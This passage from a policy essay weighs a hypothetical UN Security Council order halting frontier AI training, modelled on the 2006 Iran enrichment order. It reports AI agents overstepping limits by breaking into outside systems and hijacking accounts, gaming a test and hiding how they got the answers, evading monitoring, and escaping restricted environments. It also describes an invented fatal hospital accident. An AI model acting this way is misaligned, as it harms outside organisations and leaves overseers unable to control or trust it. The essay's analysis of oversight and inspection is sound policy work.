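2. The suspension also covers further training of models that have already passed that size, but safety tests may go on.
3. The UN Secretary-General appoints inspectors to check the halt and investigate the accident.
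4. The inspectors report within 60 days.
5. The suspension ends after 90 days unless the Council renews it.

The sponsors would be wise to add an explicit finding of a threat to the peace, which the Council left out in 2006. After deaths in three countries, they would have stronger grounds for that finding than governments have today.

The table compares this order with Resolution 1696. The AI column combines the invented terms with the institutions and evidence of late 2026.

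| Element | Iran order, 2006 | Hypothetical AI order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unresolved inspection questions and Iran's return to enrichment | A fatal accident, and doubt that the developer can prevent another |
| Fact-finding body | The IAEA, with its own inspectors | None with similar powers; outside evaluators work by agreement with developers |
| Prior legal duty | To declare nuclear material and accept inspections, but not to stop enriching | No treaty on frontier training; only company policies and a voluntary accord |
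| Addressee | Iran | All states, but chiefly the United States and China |
| Activity halted | All enrichment-related and reprocessing work, including research | The largest training runs, including further training of existing models |
| Verification | IAEA inspectors at declared sites | New inspectors at data centres, using partly untested methods |
| Deadline | One month | Immediate halt, with a report after 60 days |
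| Exit | None stated for the suspension itself | Automatic after 90 days unless renewed |

### What the order would halt

The limit is in FLOP because the arithmetic is fairly easy to count, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use FLOP for the same reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but set a much lower limit of 10^24. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Their limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times as much computation. The hypothetical order's limit is a hundred times higher than theirs because a provisional measure should stop no more than it has to.

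A fixed limit on computation weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a run just under the limit after *t* years would achieve as much as a run 3^*t* times larger today. The limit would loosen by about 30 per cent over 90 days, and by a factor of nearly 20,000 over nine years, the length of Iran's suspension. The trend might slow during a halt, but governments would have to keep lowering the limit for a long halt to work.

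The Council faced a similar problem in 2006 and included research in Iran's suspension. Scher and colleagues would also restrict AI research, although they concede that this is "normally a bad idea". A 90-day order could exempt research, because only a sudden advance would weaken the limit much in that time.

An order that covered only training would leave a bigger gap. It would have missed the best-documented incidents of 2026, which happened while developers were testing models they had already built. OpenAI's response that summer was broader, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools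 with access to the internet. The Council would probably have to cover such internal use too, with an exception for experiments that might explain the accident.

### Unresolved questions about the 2026 incidents

The hospital accident is invented, but developers' agents entered outside systems several times in 2026. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in July. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and opened non-public files. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits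 Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

The IAEA gave the Security Council a list of specific matters that Iran had not explained. A comparable list for AI developers could include these questions:

- **Have the repairs worked?** METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings in October.
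- **Has the developer found every incident?** OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face and hijacked user accounts there as early as May, nearly two months before the July break-in drew attention, according to Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?*.
- **Why did the agents do it?** Investigators first thought they were looking for the answers to a difficult test. They later found that the agents had obtained the answers within hours and then tried to conceal how they got them.
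- **Are other developers' models doing the same?** A company that has reported nothing may have safer models, or it may not have looked.

The developers have been more open than Iran was. The IAEA Board put Iran's concealment first among its reasons for involving the Council, whereas much of the public evidence about AI comes from the companies' own reports. It would be perverse to distrust companies because of those reports while leaving silent companies alone. But an honest developer can still give a false account if its AI agents have hidden their actions from it.

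The larger difference is that Iran probably had most of the missing answers, while an AI developer could hand over every record it has and still not know why its agents broke into a hospital network. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice. The Council should therefore ask only questions that the developer can answer with records and tests, such as whether a repair works or which systems the agents entered. If it asked for proof that the agents would never break into a network again, the suspension might never end.

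### Who could do the IAEA's work

The UN's scientific panel on AI and the accompanying Global Dialogue are meant to assess evidence and build agreement between countries (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). António Guterres says the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, Xinhua reports, so it could judge other people's findings with some authority. But it has no inspectors and cannot demand a company's records. The Center on International Cooperation says the Security Council also has no systematic way of drawing on such bodies.

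Some governments have institutes that test frontier models, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain and the United States set these up to work with developers voluntarily, without a right to inspect them. A government could give its institute stronger powers by law, and an institute with experienced testers could start sooner than a new UN body. But other governments would have to trust it. China is unlikely to accept an American agency's word that an American company has stopped training, and the United States is unlikely to trust a Chinese agency about a Chinese company.

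Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, have the access closest to that of IAEA inspectors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. It also keeps customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models off limits. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access as well, and only evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

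OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

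All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and that, as late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full reports. The evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published a letter opposing such commercial ties.

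None of these bodies has the IAEA's combination of treaty rights, its own staff and a board that can report a state to the Council. The Council could fill much of the gap by creating an inspectorate, as it did for Iraq in 1991. The Center on International Cooperation says the permanent members do not agree even on creating a dedicated subsidiary body for AI. This disagreement may matter less if the Council ordered a halt, because governments willing to order one would probably accept inspectors to check it. Confidentiality rules like the IAEA's could partly address the companies' fear of leaks. According to Scher and colleagues, IAEA staff must protect commercial secrets and face criminal penalties if they disclose them.

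Inspectors would find the halt easier to check than the developer's explanation, because frontier training needs large data centres, which are hard to hide. But unlike a stopped centrifuge plant, a data centre that has stopped training may not look idle, because it may still be answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could tell whether it is still training by measuring power use and network traffic, and by rerunning a sample of the work the operator has declared. They think that with current methods inspectors would have to be on site, because operators could probably get around remote monitoring.

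### Reaching companies through states

The Charter binds states, so the Council would have to order governments to stop AI companies. The Council used this approach against terrorists in Resolutions 1373 and 1540. Iran's government ran the enrichment programme and could have ordered a halt, but a government needs legal authority to stop a private training run.

The United States, where the legal authority to enforce such an order matters most, may lack it. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945, the main American statute for carrying out Council decisions, concerns Article 41 measures and economic relations with foreign countries, so a president would probably need other powers to halt a domestic company's work under Article 40. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September 2026 is voluntary. The Chinese government might find it easier to act because it already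 regulates algorithms and training data.

Iran also had treaty duties on its nuclear work before the Council acted. No such treaty covers frontier training. In the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, the International Court of Justice stated a general duty of states not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. A government might violate that duty if it knew a company's agents were breaking into foreign hospitals and did nothing, but the duty does not forbid large training runs as such.

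Companies have their own rules about when to take precautions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a system that reaches the "Critical" level of capability. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity and tightened its controls. Outsiders can cite this rule, but OpenAI wrote it, applies it and can change it.

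A government with the authority to stop a training run should be able to do so quickly. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require governments to test plans for stopping a run just before or after it crosses the compute limit.

Companies could also move their work abroad. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. All three governments would have to enforce the halt, which is a good reason to address the order to every state. But an order to every state fits awkwardly with Article 40, which lets the Council call on "the parties concerned". The sponsors could instead direct the suspension at the countries that host the largest developers and data centres, and use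 Article 41 to stop other countries from supplying chips to anyone who evades it.

### What a pause costs

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026. In August it reported a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October.

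Both pauses were reversible, and the September one was useful. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. The company then fixed the flaws. But OpenAI decided when to stop, which repairs it needed and when they were good enough. In that respect, the pauses were closer to Iran's voluntary suspension of 2003 to 2005 than to a Council order.

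The pauses also give little indication of what a longer, industry-wide halt would cost. OpenAI said its stricter security had caused "significant costs and delays", and estimated that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation being monitored. It published no figure for the cost of the pauses. Investors also have a great deal at stake. Arab News cites reports that Anthropic planned a share offering at a valuation of about 2 trillion dollars. That valuation rests partly on models the company has yet to build.

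Developers could keep selling access to their existing models during a halt, so a 90-day order would mainly delay new ones. A longer order would do more lasting damage. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so after a suspension as long as Iran's, most of the hardware bought for training would be obsolete. The public would also wait longer for any benefits from the new models.

How much a country would lose by halting depends heavily on whether its rivals stop too. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped for 90 days and Chinese ones did not, the United States would lose around two-fifths of that lead. A universal halt would roughly preserve it, which would ease American objections but make the order less attractive to China.

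Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council that his company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each system safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. That promise is hard to keep while competitors carry on, but Yoshua Bengio rejected this excuse at the same meeting: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The 2026 pauses support him for stops of up to two weeks, but a company that stopped alone for a year could lose its customers and investors to competitors.

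### The American and Chinese vetoes

An order under Article 40 needs nine votes and no veto. The United States would very probably veto one today. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, The Indian Express reports. China could veto an order that froze its companies in second place, and Russia could veto one because it opposes a UN role in regulating AI.

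The United States and China could both vote on an order that applied to them, because a party to a dispute does not have to abstain from votes under Chapter VII. A party does have to abstain under Chapter VI, but there the Council can only recommend a halt. The United States would have to abstain from a Chapter VI vote, for example, if Australia complained about the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website and Council members treated the complaint as a dispute between the two countries. A complaint about frontier AI in general might not count as a dispute, and Council members have seldom insisted on the abstention rule.

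When the permanent members ordered Iran to halt enrichment work in 2006, none of them had to stop anything, although some did the same work themselves. An order to halt frontier AI work would restrain two of them, the United States and China. It is therefore realistic only if both have already agreed to pause, perhaps after an accident that frightened them.

The main reason to involve the Council is that a bilateral deal would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that developers elsewhere would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint pause. A Council resolution could extend the agreement to countries that had not signed it. In 2015, governments similarly negotiated the nuclear agreement with Iran first, and the Council endorsed it afterwards.

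### Draft treaties and their use of the Council

Two draft treaties show how governments might agree on a halt, and both give the Security Council only a small role. Miotti wrote one in 2023 while working at Conjecture, an AI company, and Scher and colleagues published the other in November 2025.

| Feature | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
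| Closer oversight | From 10^21 FLOP | From 10^22 FLOP |
| Main decision-makers | Yearly conferences of member states, then a new agency | An Executive Council of the United States and China, acting by consensus |
| Role of the Security Council | Receives reports of suspected dangerous development | Hears appeals for action; may receive unresolved cases |
| Exit | The agency may lift the ban on "compelling evidence" that it can build such AI safely | When the dangers are no longer catastrophic; suggested tests include years of success in AI safety research |

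Miotti's draft is closer to the Iranian model because it brings suspicions to the Council, much as the IAEA did. It does not specify how the Council should respond, and it leaves inspections to later negotiations.

Scher and colleagues give far more detail about enforcement. Under their draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run in the monitored range, in writing and on site. A new technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. Countries would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. But the United States and China would both have to agree to such an inspection, so either could block one on its own territory, and the veto would in effect move from the Security Council to a smaller body.

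The draft also lets a member state act alone as a last resort, by sabotage or even air strikes, against a country that is building superhuman AI, whether or not that country has joined the treaty. An appeal to the Security Council is among the steps that should normally come first. The draft bases the use of force on self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and a training run is hard to describe as one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of countries that have not signed it, so a Council decision would be a much firmer legal basis for acting against them.

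Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on Iran and the air strikes of June 2025 as precedents for such protective actions. The strikes are a weak argument for them, because although they damaged Iran's enrichment plants, inspectors lost track of a large stock of highly enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy chips but leave nobody sure where copies of the model had gone.

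Both drafts are long-term bans with vague conditions for ending them. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment and found that none specifies what has to happen for the whole treaty to end. Finke looks for conditions that accurately reflect the danger and that everyone can check, and notes that these two aims conflict. Governments can easily check whether 90 days have passed, for example, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. An expert panel's judgement might be more accurate, but governments could dispute it.

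Finke recommends starting with a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. That would suit a provisional measure. In the Iranian case, a permanent member could keep the measures in force by vetoing their removal, whereas it could end an AI order that expires unless renewed by vetoing the renewal. The United States and China would find such an order much easier to accept, but either could let it lapse before anyone had answered the questions. Developers might also spend the 90 days preparing larger runs to start when the order ended.

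### Whether the analogy holds

The best argument for using the Iranian precedent is that the Council would again face a known capability and a doubt about control. In 2006 it knew that Iran could enrich uranium but not what Iran would do with it. After the hospital accident, it would know that the agents could break into critical systems but not whether their developer could stop them. In both cases the people doing the work would be better able to supply evidence than the people at risk, and a short suspension would give investigators time.

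The case for acting would be stronger than it was against Iran. The agents in the example would have killed people, whereas Iran's centrifuges had injured nobody. The timetable might also be shorter. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was years away from having enough material for a bomb, while Amodei has written that he worries a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. This is one developer's fear, not an established finding, but the Council would have reason to take it seriously after a fatal accident.

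An opponent could answer that governments should require better containment instead of a halt to training, because the incidents of 2026 happened when developers failed to contain their agents. The Council could demand that states keep such agents off the internet until inspectors have tested the containment. This would deal with most of what went wrong in 2026 with much less disruption. It would be less reliable against more capable agents, since agents in OpenAI's tests escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

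The opponent's better point is that a developer may have no way to end the halt. Iran could have stopped enriching, opened its workshops and produced its records. A developer could take equivalent steps and still be unable to prove that its next model will be safe, because the science to prove it may not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who believes that will want the halt to last until the science exists, however long it takes. Such a halt may be justified, but Article 40 is a poor basis for a prohibition of unknown length.

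These objections have less force against a 90-day suspension tied to one accident. The inspectors would only have to find out which systems the agents entered, whether other developers have the same weakness, and whether the repairs work. They could do most of that in 90 days if they had access from the first day. OpenAI took more than two months to get from Altman's promise of embedded evaluators to signed agreements, so governments would need to settle the terms of access before any accident.
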